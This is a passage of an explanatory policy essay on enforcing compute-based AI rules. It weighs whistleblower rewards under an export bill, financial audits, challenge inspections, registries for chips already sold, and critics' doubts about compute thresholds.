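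The bill generally excludes people from rewards if they learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work. They can still claim a reward if they raised the matter inside the company at least 120 days earlier, or if they had reason to believe the company was obstructing an investigation. Compliance and audit staff may be among the few employees outside a secret training project who see its purchases.

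American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so smuggling $31 million of hardware could lead to a $62 million fine and, at the bill's rate of 10% to 30%, a reward of $6 million to $19 million. But the bill grants a share only of what the government collects, which may be nothing if the evader is abroad or bankrupt. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, so the same percentages would produce a reward of only $100,000 to $300,000, at most a year's pay for the engineers assumed in the cost estimates. A reward programme aimed at secret training would need higher fines or rewards that did not depend on fines.

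The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, and its sponsors welcomed the vote in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), published by Senator Mark Warner's office. CongressDocket, a website that tracks legislation, lists the bill as held at the House desk since 21 May. It was not among the three chip bills that The Business Times named in December. The United States therefore does not yet have such a programme for export violations, and even if enacted, the bill would not cover secret training on lawfully bought chips.

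Financial investigators could instead audit firms that bought unexplained amounts of hardware, much as banks look for customers who split their deposits. Rahman argues that a private company in a market economy could not easily hide spending of $441 million, let alone several billion. This argument is convincing for the largest networks but much less so for smaller ones. Many companies spend $31 million on computers for ordinary reasons, and $1.6 million would attract no attention. Most banks also have no reason to know what a customer's servers are for, so chip dealers would have to collect that information. Such checks have not stopped smugglers from moving hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

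Once investigators have a lead, they can carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Rahman cites the precedent of US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, and puts them at 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. However, the two countries suspended those inspections in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed them. Nuclear inspectors also knew which bases to visit. If 34 small sites were scattered among 100,000 buildings that could house them, a year's 18 visits, made at random, would have a 0.6% chance of finding one.

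Equipment or records found on a well-chosen visit to one site could lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. Closing sites one at a time might not stop the training run, because the others could continue it.

Enforcement is harder when the evader is a government, which keeps its own chip records, controls its own police and banks, and can refuse to let inspectors in, although a refusal would itself arouse suspicion. Other governments would have to rely on intelligence and their own sales records. Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state but believes that a combination could make its activities visible again. MIRI is more confident and considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Iraq, however, hid its enrichment programme from inspectors until it lost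 a war. Neither Rahman nor MIRI gives a probability.

### Chips already sold

Location checks and offline licensing depend on features that current chips mostly lack. Rahman notes that manufacturers can add them later only if a chip already has suitable firmware, and expects this limitation to last as long as today's chips remain useful. An evader could also mix older, untracked chips with newer ones in the same run.

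The draft treaty calls for finding existing chips and bringing them under supervision as soon as it takes effect. MIRI expects this to cover "a very large percentage" of them, but even a small remainder would be enough for an evader. If inspectors found 99.9% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, 22,000 would be left, more than four times what a 10^26 FLOP run on small sites with fast connections would need. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, though, and an evader that tried to buy them would risk approaching an informant.

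Wear will not close the gap quickly. If chips fail at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 and a third of those failures are permanent, about a quarter of the chips would stop working within five years of continuous use. Chips in storage would last longer.

When a registry starts matters more than how sophisticated it is. A simple sales record started now would cover chips sold before 2030, which a perfect tracking device introduced that year would miss. The burden on lawful owners would be modest if they only had to report purchases and transfers, but they would have to trust the authorities to protect a list of valuable equipment that thieves and foreign spies would want.

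### Can anyone enforce compute rules?

Some critics think these measures cannot make compute-based rules work. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks compute thresholds will fail. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that governing compute would mean controlling all distributed computing, because AI runs on the same networks and machines as everything else. On that view, a rule strict enough to work would control too much other computing to be acceptable.

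An article on distributed training in the AI policy publication Transformer argues that only a few large buyers could pay for such a run and that the authorities can watch their purchases. A regulator would need to supervise only the specialised chips that a few companies design and sell in large orders, not every computer.

This reply is stronger for larger runs. It is strong for a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute for Grok 4, and for any network that costs billions. It is weak for a run of 10^25 FLOP, since thousands of companies could afford the $31 million, and it fails for the draft treaty's ban, which an evader could break with 32 chips. Ball's prediction is therefore most plausible for bans with low thresholds. Companies that sell their models have reasons to obey disclosure rules even if regulators never search for hidden chips.

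Mueller's objection becomes more serious as algorithms improve, because regulators must then control smaller and more common machines to prevent the same capability. Barnett accepts this and suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would be more intrusive.

That burden would grow quickly. If algorithms improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under the treaty, regulators would have to lower a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to about seven after two years, which is less than one standard server, and to less than one H100 after seven years, just to hold an unregistered site to the same capability. The first cut would affect university laboratories and small companies. Later cuts would affect individuals with powerful gaming computers, whom the treaty was meant to leave alone.
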